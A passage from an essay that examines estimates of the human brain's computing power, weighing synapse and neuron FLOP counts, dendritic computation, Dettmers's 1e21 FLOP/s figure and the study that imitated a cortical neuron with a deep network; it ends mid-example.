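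### From one spike to a figure for the whole brain

If these arguments are right, a modeller can represent a spike's arrival at a synapse with a few arithmetic operations and ignore the synapse the rest of the time. Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the number of FLOPs per arrival:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100\text{ FLOPs}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ FLOP/s}$$

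Multiplying the first two factors assumes that the average neuron's firing rate is also the rate at which an average synapse receives spikes. This would be wrong if fast-firing cells had unusually many or few outgoing connections. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that this assumption makes the estimate too high. The neurons that fire fastest tend to be small, so he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average once each cell is weighted by its synapses. He also prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15, partly because the higher number seems to be based on every neuron having as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. With these changes, he gets 1e13 to 1e14 arrivals per second. Zador's rough calculation for the cortex alone uses 1e10 neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing once a second, at one FLOP per arrival, which puts it at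 the bottom of that range.

The figure of one FLOP is based on the assumption that an arriving spike only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. An artificial neuron also has to multiply each input by its weight, but a model of individual spikes can skip the multiplication because a spike either occurs or doesn't. The figure leaves out the randomness of neurotransmitter release, which Christiano thinks a model could imitate with little compute by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution. It also leaves out the way the current through a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike for this, while Marblestone expects that a model could simplify it or omit it.

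Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs is a safety margin rather than a measurement. It covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for whatever else he may have missed. Marblestone's best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs. He can imagine a synapse with dozens of possible states, whose effect depends on its recent activity, on nearby neuromodulators and on which receptors are active. But he would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms, each of them noisy.

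The calculation also assumes that an idle synapse requires no computation. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that comes to 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Each update takes at least one FLOP, so even the lowest total reaches the top of Carlsmith's range. Current AI hardware has a similar problem, since it often multiplies by zero. Carlsmith regards these extra operations as an engineering problem, not as a sign that the brain's work requires them. At least one large simulation has updated its synapses only when spikes arrived. But the assumption fails if something important changes at a synapse between spikes.

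The estimate so far leaves out the computation needed to decide whether each neuron fires. This could take roughly as much computation as the synapses do, even though a brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, because a model may have to check each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second, while the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less. For 1e11 neurons, Carlsmith gets about 1e13 FLOP/s if each performs one simple operation every 10 milliseconds. Izhikevich's two-equation model, at 13 FLOPs per millisecond, gives about 1e15, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model gives about 1e17. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley includes more than the brain's tasks need, so he uses it as his upper figure. His range for firing decisions, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is therefore the same as his range for synapses, and adding the two at most doubles the total, before counting learning.

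Byrnes thinks even the middle of this range is generous. If dendrites mostly compute ANDs and ORs, each arriving spike might need much less than one FLOP. He would also divide the estimate by perhaps another 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly on a chip without simulating neurons. He says he has no justification for that number. In a 2025 update, he notes that a perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo games console struggled to reach full speed on a three-gigahertz computer, while rougher emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. He concludes that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist. He sounds less sure in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, his reply to Tim Dettmers's estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s, where he calls it an open question how much computation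 brain-like algorithms need.

### How much can dendrites add?

The calculation treats each neuron as a point, but inputs can interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body. Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of the dendrites limits how much computation this can add. *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024) uses a model of the kind he had in mind. Experiments have found that inputs combine nonlinearly within a single branch but not across branches, so the model adds up the inputs on each branch, passes each total through a nonlinear function g, adds the results at the cell body and compares the sum with a threshold T:

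$$y = \Theta\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\ \text{on branch}\ k} w_i x_i\big) - T\Big)$$

Here K is the number of branches, and Θ gives 1, a spike, if the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise.

Carlsmith calculates how many FLOPs a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs, allowing one for each addition and a generous 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, or 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic subunits, each subunit adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function. That takes 110 FLOPs per subunit, or 1,100 for all ten. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final nonlinear function, which takes 20 more and brings the total to 1,120. This neuron can compute things that a point neuron can't, but needs only 11% more FLOPs.

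Each extra subunit adds 11 FLOPs, but the branching shape of the dendrites limits the number of subunits. Two or more signals become one wherever branches meet, so 1,000 inputs can meet at no more than 999 junctions before only one signal is left. Even with a subunit for every input, the dendrites would add 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times what the point neuron uses. If every synapse could quickly influence every other, the number of interactions would instead grow with the square of the number of synapses, and 1,000 inputs would have about half a million pairs. Marblestone finds the argument plausible because activity in one part of the tree can't quickly affect a distant part, but he would like it stated more precisely. The argument also assumes that each nonlinear function takes few FLOPs and that signals don't pass through many of them in a row between junctions. Spikes that travel back into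 the dendrites are a further complication.

Several neuroscientists expect that modeling dendrites would require only a small increase in computation. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith found that his models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and that certain nonlinearities in the dendrites would greatly reduce the number. He thinks including them might only double the computation. Zador spent much of his doctorate on the idea that dendrites are the key difference between brains and artificial networks. He eventually concluded that a handful of artificial neurons could do the work of one biological neuron, including its dendrites.

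### Where the tree argument breaks down

The calculation for 1,000 inputs counts one FLOP for every input, whether or not a spike arrives. The whole-brain estimate counts FLOPs only for spikes that arrive, and Carlsmith points out that dendrites can then require much more compute in relative terms.

If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, one spike reaches the neuron every millisecond on average, and adding it to the voltage takes one FLOP. If the model also checks each millisecond whether the neuron fires, at 10 FLOPs per check, a point neuron needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond. Updating 100 dendritic subunits every millisecond adds 1,000 FLOPs for their nonlinear functions and 100 for summing their outputs at the cell body, for a total of 1,111. This is 101 times as many FLOPs as the point neuron needs, and more than 1,000 times as many as the synaptic addition alone. Even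 if each nonlinear function took only one FLOP, the total would be about 200 times as many as the synaptic addition.

When spikes are sparse and subunits update constantly, the computation a neuron requires is nearly proportional to its number of subunits, whereas when every input requires computation, going from one subunit to ten hardly changes the total. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled an estimate that about five subunits would be enough, which would make the neuron require six times as much computation as a point neuron. Another expert, Markus Meister, suggested that two linked point neurons, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the dendrites, could account for much of what a pyramidal cell does.

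A model might also avoid most of the updates. It could recalculate a subunit only when a spike arrives there or, as Christiano suggests for whole neurons, collect inputs over a longer period and then calculate when the cell would have fired. This is easy if a branch's voltage fades predictably between spikes, but harder if slow NMDA currents keep changing how the branch will respond.

The failure of the tree argument changes the estimate for the whole brain less than a factor of 100 might suggest. At 1,111 FLOPs per millisecond each, 1e11 neurons would need about 1.1e17 FLOP/s, roughly what Carlsmith already allows for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Estimates of 1e14 or 1e15 FLOP/s would be hard to defend, but the upper end of the range would still hold unless each neuron had many more than 100 subunits or each subunit needed more computation.

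### Druckmann's doubts

Shaul Druckmann says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019) that models with a few dendritic subunits are a guess about what it takes to reproduce a neuron's response to realistic inputs. Nobody can record all the inputs that reach a neuron in a living brain, or stimulate all its synapses in arbitrary combinations. He says that ten layers of artificial neurons might be a manageable substitute for one cell and that 500 would be painful, but the number needed is unknown.

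He also thinks that some of the evidence for simple models comes from tests that favour them. Many dendritic effects are strongest when inputs arrive close together in time on the same stretch of branch, and there is evidence that this happens in living brains. Randomly scattered inputs trigger these effects less often, so tests that use them may make the neuron seem easier to imitate than it is. One modelling competition assumed that dendrites simply add up random inputs. The organisers used this assumption to generate a current, injected it into the cell body and asked competitors to predict the spikes. Simple models can do well on this test, but it bypasses the dendrites, whose role is in dispute.

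Druckmann is also suspicious of the field's drift towards simple models. Leading journals published many papers on the detailed biophysics of single neurons in the 1990s and now publish almost none. He attributes the decline to a shortage of data to constrain the models, and doesn't know of any result showing that the details average out across large groups of neurons. He thinks starting from simple models is fair and practical, but suspects that if the details did matter, neuroscientists could not currently tell.

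Even so, he would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence contained much biological detail. He expects them to look like giant networks of simple artificial neurons, because engineers can produce the useful nonlinearities more efficiently in other ways. Byrnes and Zador have a similar view of the units of an intelligent machine, but this view doesn't support their low estimates of computing power. If replacing one biological neuron took a thousand simple units, a network of them could still need a lot of computing power.

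## The case that a neuron's complexity is part of its work

The case for complex neurons is mostly about dendrites, which make up more than 90% of neuronal tissue, according to a figure Carlsmith cites. Dendrites produce spikes of their own, which can change whether and how often the cell fires, so a model that leaves them out could lose more than it would if they only carried small voltages to the cell body. The review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes the spike that leaves along the axon as only the last step in a series of nonlinear operations, many of which happen in the dendrites.

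### How dendrites combine their inputs

Even a dendrite without active channels doesn't add up its inputs exactly. Current enters at an excitatory synapse because the voltage inside the cell is well below the level at which the current would stop. Each input narrows that gap, so the next one on the same branch lets in less current. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated a human cortical neuron and found that the combined effect of inputs through AMPA receptors, which open quickly and don't depend on voltage, was always less than the sum of their separate effects.

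NMDA receptors have the opposite effect because inputs on the same branch help unblock each other's channels. When enough synapses are active, the unblocking becomes a chain reaction called an NMDA spike, and the branch acts roughly like an AND gate. NMDA currents also caused most of the Jerusalem group's difficulty in imitating its simulated neuron. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, which combined both types of receptor, the timing of inputs mattered more than whether the synapses were all on one branch or spread over several. Inputs that arrived at random moments over most of a second produced a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects, while inputs that arrived all at once mostly produced a smaller one.

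Calcium spikes can link distant parts of the cell. In the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex's layer 5, a long apical dendrite runs from the cell body towards the surface of the brain. When the neuron fires, the spike travels down the axon and also back up into the dendrites, as a back-propagating spike. If it arrives while the far end of the apical dendrite is receiving input, together they can open enough calcium channels to start a calcium spike. This lasts much longer than an ordinary spike and can make the cell body fire a burst of spikes. The burst signals that input to the far dendrite coincided with input near the cell body. A point neuron adds both kinds of input to a single voltage, so it can't distinguish such a coincidence from a larger input of one kind.

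Calcium spikes also occur in living brains. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) describes how researchers imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of rats while stimulating the animals' whiskers. Dendritic calcium rose sharply during complex spikes in the far dendrites and when the cell body fired in bursts.

None of this proves that the neuron's job is complicated. Eliasmith told Carlsmith that some active channels may make a neuron simpler to model, because they boost distant inputs that would otherwise fade on the way to the cell body. A dendrite that used its channels only to boost inputs would behave more like the wire in a point neuron. The case for complexity therefore needs examples in which dendritic spikes do something that adding up inputs can't.

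### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a dendritic spike that gets smaller as the input gets stronger. They used slices of apparently healthy cortex that surgeons had removed from 27 people with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. They attached one electrode to a neuron's cell body and another to its apical dendrite, and injected current into the dendrite.

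When the current was strong enough, spikes began in the dendrite. Blocking the calcium channels stopped them, but blocking the sodium channels didn't. The spikes were largest when the current just reached the threshold. On the fitted curve, they shrank to a little over a third of their full size when the current was about 40% above the threshold, whereas an ordinary spike at the cell body hardly changes size as the current increases. One neuron fired when the current into its dendrite was 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it was weaker or stronger.

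This unusual response would let a dendrite compute exclusive-or, or XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and gives 0 if both or neither are. A unit that adds up two weighted inputs and fires when the total exceeds a threshold T can't do this. To fire for either input alone, it needs weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are both greater than T. To stay silent without any input, it needs a T of zero or more. But then

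$$w_1 + w_2 > 2T \ge T$$

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Artificial networks get around this with an extra layer of units. A dendrite whose spikes shrink under strong input doesn't need one.

In a compartmental model of a human neuron, Gidon and colleagues placed two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of the apical dendrite. Either group alone set off a large dendritic spike, but both together set off a much smaller one. When they added 20 inhibitory synapses, the large spike returned, so in this case inhibition made the dendrite more excitable.

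The recordings support a narrower claim than the model does. The electrodes delivered artificial current, so the experiment didn't test whether two groups of real synapses would cancel each other in this way. In 20 of 37 neurons, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire, so whatever those dendrites were computing didn't by itself produce a signal to other cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* credits human neurons of this type with abilities that the equivalent rat neurons lack. Matthew Larkum, the senior author of the human study, was more cautious in remarks that ECN Berlin published. He said that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they operate when the whole brain is active.

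Li and colleagues tested whether the XOR effect would persist with less orderly input. They put the earlier study's mathematical description of the dendritic spike into simulated human neurons of three shapes and activated the synapses at random times. The cell body fired when either group of synapses was active alone and stopped firing when both were, so the result could reach other cells. The effect disappeared when all the synapses were activated at the same instant. Because the simulations assume the earlier description of the spike is right, they can't confirm that real dendrites compute XOR, but they show conditions in which it would work.

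XOR also takes only a handful of FLOPs. One artificial unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and subtracting the second result from the first gives the answer. The human recordings are good evidence that some dendrites respond in a way that a point neuron leaves out. But a neuron would have to do many such operations at once, or something much harder to reproduce than XOR, to raise estimates of the brain's computing power by much.

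### Dendritic spikes in moving rats

Better evidence that dendrites are very active in normal life comes from rats that were free to run and sleep. An electrode that punctures a thin dendrite soon kills it if the animal moves. In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (2017), Moore, Ravassard and colleagues avoided this problem by using tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally record spikes from outside the cell. Glial cells gradually form a sheath around an implanted tetrode. The researchers think this sheath occasionally trapped a dendrite between the wire tips and sealed it off from its surroundings, which let them record its voltage without piercing it.

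Moore and colleagues obtained 25 such recordings in nine rats, some lasting several days. During slow-wave sleep, the dendrites spiked about five times as often as the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons. The researchers state in their summary that the dendrites spiked ten times as often during exploration, but the median rates they report for free movement, 12.8 spikes per second for dendrites and 2.0 for cell bodies, give a ratio closer to six. The dendritic voltage also fluctuated continuously, by more than the height of the spikes. The higher it rose, the more often the dendrite spiked, and the researchers call this a hybrid of analogue and digital signalling.

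In the parietal cortex, 10 of 24 dendrites changed their spike rate significantly with the rat's speed and direction of turning, as did 146 of 245 pyramidal cell bodies. The cell bodies' activity best matched the movement the rat made about 140 milliseconds later. The dendrites' activity showed no clear lead, which suggests that the cell bodies weren't just repeating the dendrites' signals.

These numbers are uncertain. The researchers identified the recordings as dendritic from indirect evidence, such as the shape of the spikes, and call the dendrites "putative". They recorded the cell bodies with other nearby tetrodes, so the ratios compare two groups of neurons rather than two parts of the same neuron. Only 13% of the tetrodes produced a dendritic recording, and hardly any of the recorded dendrites fired less than once a second. A silent dendrite would be harder to recognise, so the average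 could be too high. But even if the true ratio were two or three, many dendritic spikes would never lead to a spike at the cell body, and a model that tracks only the cell's output would miss most of them.

### Why costly activity suggests a use

Dendritic spikes use energy because the cell has to pump ions back across the membrane afterwards. Moore and colleagues suggest that these spikes could dominate neural tissue's energy consumption. Carlsmith infers that if this is right, the spikes are probably important for something, since energy is scarce. An animal that spent much of its food on useless electrical activity would be at a disadvantage, so natural selection should have reduced the waste.

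Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, makes a broader version of this argument in a 2015 blog post. He writes that the number of neurons in each species' brain is close to the most that its diet can support, and that humans could sustain so many only after they learned to cook. He expects evolution to optimise most strongly the functions that use the most energy, and so thinks the brain's complexity exists because it improves information processing.

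This is a good reason to doubt that dendritic spikes are an accident, but it doesn't show what they are for. They might help synapses learn, or they might carry distant inputs to the cell body, which a model could do by making those inputs stronger. Energy use is also a poor measure of how much computation a replacement would need. A neuron has to move ions across a membrane to add two signals, while a chip can add them without ions. Evolution could have made the brain very efficient for something built from cells and still left it with many energy-intensive steps that another machine wouldn't need.

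### Dettmers's estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s

To quantify the case for complex neurons, Dettmers compares a single neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network common in image recognition that passes small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. In his analogy, the amount of neurotransmitter released and the number of receptors together act as the weights. Signals spreading along a dendrite's branches over a short period act as a filter over both space and time. A dendritic spike strongly amplifies the signals in nearby branches, so he compares it to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. He compares the randomness of firing to dropout, a training method that switches off units at random.

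He then counts the operations this would take:

$$8.6\times10^{10} \times 200 \times (10{,}000 \times 5) \times (5 \times 50 \times 5) \approx 1.1\times10^{21}$$

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6e10 | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | updates per second |
| 10,000 × 5 | synapses per neuron × recent time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | branches per dendrite × dendrites per neuron × recent time steps |

This comes to about 1.25e10 FLOP/s for each neuron. Elsewhere in the post, Dettmers gives 200 per second as an average firing rate, which is hundreds of times higher than the brain's energy supply seems to allow. In his reply, Byrnes more charitably takes the 200 as how many times a second a simulation updates the neuron. The factors of five for time come from psychology. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames per second,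 and Dettmers settles on five. But at 200 updates per second, five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. Covering 80 to 200 milliseconds would take 16 to 40 steps, so correcting this would raise the estimate further.

Dettmers calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out glia, electrical synapses, gene regulation and much else. However, his post also describes a way to model the part he includes with less computation. Brain simulations usually calculate the spread of charge with Euler's method, which updates the voltages in small, approximate steps. He says this is very efficient and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He prefers convolution because researchers know how to train networks that use it. That may be a good reason to use convolution when designing a network, but it doesn't mean the brain needs at least as much computation as convolution does.

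Byrnes objects mainly to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. The formula counts an operation for every combination of a synapse and a branch, even though each synapse sits on only one branch. If a synapse affects a distant branch at all, he argues, a program can calculate that effect from a summary of what is happening in the synapse's own dendrite, such as whether the dendrite is spiking. The program can therefore process each synapse once and each branch once, and add the operations. With 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that means 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

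He also rejects the two fives for time, which multiply the total by 25. A program doesn't have to go back over the last five steps if it stores the neuron's current state and updates it, as the leaky integrate-and-fire model does with its voltage. Since most synapses haven't received a spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, he thinks a program could skip enough of them to save roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, his count is about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat the reduced figure as his own estimate of the brain's needs, because he was only arguing against 1e21.

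The objection to multiplying synapses by branches seems decisive. Even a detailed biophysical model doesn't calculate the effect of every synapse on every branch separately, because each compartment exchanges current only with the compartments it touches. Dendritic spikes that amplify activity in neighbouring branches don't change this, since a program can pass the amplification from one branch to the next. An estimate as high as 1e21 would need some other justification, such as a very large amount of computation within each branch.

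Byrnes wrote the reply in 2021. In a note added in December 2025, he said he no longer endorsed many details of the reply's opening section, which includes his remark that the computing needs of brain-like algorithms were an open question. But he stood by everything from his analysis of the 1e21 figure onwards, and was more confident in it than ever.

The part Byrnes stands by also covers the processes that Dettmers left out. He points out that biology can do a simple job in a very complicated way. Some circuits of neurons produce regular rhythms in ways that have baffled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can write a sine function in one line. He also doubts that human learning depends on very intricate rules, because people can learn rocket engineering, which none of their distant ancestors did. A learning method that general can't assume much beyond things like patterns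 recurring and objects having parts. He describes this as a clash of intuitions, not a rigorous argument. One weakness is that a general method with short rules can still take a lot of computation to run.

### When nobody knows which details matter

Some people who accept that Dettmers's arithmetic is wrong still think we should assume that neurons are complex until someone shows otherwise. Stephen Larson, who works on the nematode simulation and prefers to plan for the most demanding case, told Carlsmith that the successes of simple models may reflect selection bias. Researchers publish the cases in which a simple model worked, and the phenomena that no simple model has captured may be the ones that need a complex model. If so, success with a dozen circuits is weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

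Carlsmith replies that simple models may have done best near the senses and muscles because inputs and outputs are easier to identify and measure there. Neurons deeper in the cortex might be just as simple but harder to test. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the lack of successful models for deeper neurons isn't strong evidence that they are complex. But it doesn't provide evidence that they are simple.

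Planning for the demanding case makes sense when it would be hard to detect that a model is too simple. A team that leaves out something important could spend years adjusting a model that can never work, while a team that includes too much mostly wastes computing power. But this rule gives no way to decide how much detail is enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, cited by Carlsmith, estimate that tracking the states of the brain's protein complexes would take about 1e27 FLOP/s, and simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules about 1e43. Both are more demanding than anything Dettmers proposed. Anyone who stops at dendrites assumes that most of the chemistry can be left out, and needs evidence for that just as someone who stops at point neurons needs evidence for leaving out dendrites.

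### Is a functionally equivalent neuron impossible?

*It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (Parra, 2025) counts many more of these details as part of a neuron's work. Parra puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ignore what happens inside a neuron, and points out that even a single-celled organism can find food, avoid predators and perhaps learn. He also argues that an artificial neuron can't be fully equivalent to a real one, however much detail its designers include.

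One of Parra's reasons is ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field produced by some neurons affects others without passing through a synapse. Artificial networks don't normally include this. Parra doubts that anyone could reproduce the field's effects on inputs and outputs, but accepts that it might be possible. He thinks the copy would still be too slow, because the brain's physical material determines how fast it processes information, and fields can act almost instantly. He compares the copy to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. He also thinks it wouldn't help to slow down the whole simulation so that events keep their relative timing, because beyond a certain level of detail, the fields interact so intricately that simulating even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe.

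Parra is right that running time is part of a neuron's function. An artificial neuron that produced the correct spikes a second late would be useless in a living brain. But how fast it must run depends on the neurons that receive its signals. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, and a one-gigahertz chip completes two million clock cycles in that time. The copy also only has to reproduce the electric field's effect on when neurons fire, to whatever accuracy the brain's tasks require, rather than the field at every point in space. That could still take a lot of computation, but Parra doesn't show that it would take an impossible amount. His estimate that a simulation would take longer than the age of the universe applies to simulating the underlying physics in full.

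Parra is mainly interested in consciousness. Philosophers have argued that if someone replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial ones that did the same job, your behaviour wouldn't change and so your experience wouldn't either. Parra rejects the conclusion that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious, because he thinks experience may belong to the brain's physical fields. If he is right, a simulation that leaves out those fields isn't conscious, however well it performs.

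That claim doesn't depend on whether artificial neurons can do the brain's tasks. Mitchell Porter, who sympathises with Parra's view of consciousness, makes a similar point in a comment on the essay. He says that hidden complexity in neurons might mean that an emulation needs finer detail, but that this doesn't refute the theory that the mind is a computation. Parra compares the brain to a laser beam, whose full causal behaviour only another laser can reproduce. In a footnote, he considers the objection that a laser pointer is unnecessary because a stick can also point at things, and replies that pointing may never have been what mattered. He could be right about consciousness, but a comparison of computing power is only about performing tasks, which correspond to pointing in his example.

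## Does the difficulty of imitating a neuron measure its computing power?

The Jerusalem group reached their figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons by training networks to imitate one cell and seeing how large the networks had to be. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London proposed using that size as an index of the cell's computational power. They added that this works only under certain assumptions, and the main objections to this measure are objections to those assumptions.

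### Training networks to predict a cell's spikes

The researchers first tested their method on a case where they already knew the answer. They simulated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses and trained a network to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would fire, given the input spikes of the previous 80 milliseconds. A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between its inputs and its output) did this very well. Its learned weights were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and they were smaller for older spikes, matching the decay of the simulated voltage. The method correctly showed that one artificial unit is enough to imitate a point neuron.

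The main target was a detailed biophysical model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which Segev and other colleagues published in 2011. Each dendritic compartment has 12 types of ion channel, and a zone in the apical dendrite can produce calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every segment of the dendrites, 1,278 synapses in all, and gave the excitatory ones both AMPA and NMDA receptors. They sent random spikes to all the synapses at rates that changed over time. At its highest rate, the input matched that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The cell fired about once a second on average.

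Ordinary networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, failed to imitate this cell at any size the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. Each unit in such a network receives the layer below's output over a window of recent milliseconds and applies the same weights at every moment. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four.

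The seven-layer network predicted 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. The researchers scored its spike predictions using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

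This network had an AUC of 0.9911, which is probably what Quanta Magazine meant by "99% accuracy", but that isn't the percentage of spikes it predicted correctly. The cell fired in only one millisecond out of every 1,000, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time and still have an AUC of 0.5. To turn the ratings into definite predictions, the researchers accepted false alarms in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike, which allows about two false alarms a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these may be near misses, because a prediction that is one millisecond early counts as wrong. As the researchers point out, a perfect copy of the spike train shifted by one millisecond would score no hits, even though it would be a very good prediction.

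They then removed the NMDA receptors and increased the number of input spikes so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then did as well as the seven-layer network had before, with an AUC of 0.9913. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so the cell's shape and its other channels made some difference, but most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. Even the receptors were easy to imitate on a small scale, since four hidden units were enough for one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses in a model of a mouse neuron.

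### A model of a model

The networks imitated a model of a neuron, not a living cell. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the study only compares one model with another. She said real neurons might be more complex, since nobody can record a real neuron's full input-output function. In the discussion of St Jules's post, Byrnes likewise called the network "an approximation of an approximation of a neuron".

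The difficulty of imitation could also overstate a neuron's computing power. Researchers have measured few of the parameters in such models, so the network may have had to reproduce quirks of the simulation that no rat neuron has. The effect of the random inputs is uncertain. They include many patterns that a brain would never send, and a copy that only had to handle realistic patterns might be smaller. But if Druckmann is right about clustered inputs, the neuron's responses to realistic patterns could be harder to copy.

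### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

The network in the 2020 version had seven layers of 128 hidden units, or 896 in total. Quanta Magazine reports that the group tried up to 256 units per layer, and that most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units in total. ELSC's *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, an article from the group's research centre, puts the number at 600 to 900.

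London warned against using this result to convert biological neurons into a number of artificial ones. He told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's number of layers and its complexity isn't obvious, so nobody can say how much complexity a fifth layer adds. Needing 1,000 units also doesn't make the biological neuron 1,000 times as complex as one unit. A network with one hidden layer might eventually imitate the same cell if the layer were wide enough, but it would probably need far more units, data and training time.

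The count of units also leaves out their size. Each unit in the first layer has 44,730 inputs, one for each of the 1,278 synapses at each millisecond of a 35-millisecond window. An artificial neuron with 100 inputs does about 450 times less arithmetic.

### The compute for a whole brain

Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic the seven-layer network performs for each millisecond it simulates, and Beniaguev told him that the estimate looked about right. The basic step is a multiply-add, which multiplies an input by its weight and adds the result to a running total, and so takes two FLOPs:

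$$\underbrace{1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{first layer}} + \underbrace{6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{other six layers}} \approx 5.7\text{ million} + 3.4\text{ million} \approx 9\text{ million}$$

At 1,000 milliseconds per second and two FLOPs per multiply-add, this comes to about 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell. A brain of 1e11 such cells would need 2e21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure that Carlsmith used as the upper end of his range. This is close to Dettmers's 1e21, and both estimates are based on convolution, which reprocesses the recent past at every step.

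Even the network that Beniaguev and colleagues built doesn't need all of this arithmetic. Nearly all of the 44,730 inputs to a first-layer unit are zeros, because few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond. At most, about 16 input spikes arrive per millisecond, or 560 in the whole window. A program that added up only the weights for those spikes would need about 72,000 additions for the first layer instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds. The other layers would still need 3.4 million multiply-adds, so the total would fall by about 60%.

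Carlsmith counted the result as evidence for very high estimates, but not strong evidence. He was reluctant to rely on a single new study, and noted that the network had to predict both the voltage and the individual spikes very precisely, a precision the brain's tasks may not require. He also thought a more thorough search might find a smaller network. But he accepted that even 2e21 could be too low if a faithful copy needed a more complex model of the cell or a finer time step.

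Kokotajlo tried a similar calculation in the discussion of St Jules's post, before he had read the study. He guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters and asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. At one FLOP per parameter per millisecond, each neuron would need 1e8 FLOP/s. He then multiplied by 1e11 neurons and wrote down 1e17 FLOP/s, but the product is 1e19. Because 1e17 is the top of Carlsmith's range, the mistake made it look as if neurons this complex would hardly change the existing estimates. The remaining gap, between 1e19 and 2e21, arises because the network has about 90 times as many parameters as he guessed and because the higher figure counts two FLOPs per parameter instead of one.

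### What happens if the roles are reversed?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the same discussion. He acknowledged that the study's main purpose wasn't to compare the power of real and artificial neurons, but thought the figure of 1,000 was misleading when used that way.

Irving's first complaint was that the researchers never tested how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one. If that number is also large, much of the difficulty of imitating a biological neuron comes from a mismatch between the two kinds of unit.

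A small example shows how imitation can be costly in both directions. Suppose that one computer consists of units that output a smooth wave, sin *x*, and another consists of units that output a square wave, which is +1 whenever sin *x* is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. Both computers can stretch their waves, shift them, change their height and add them together. The first computer can imitate a square wave by adding up smooth waves of higher and higher frequency:

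$$\text{square}(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots\right)$$

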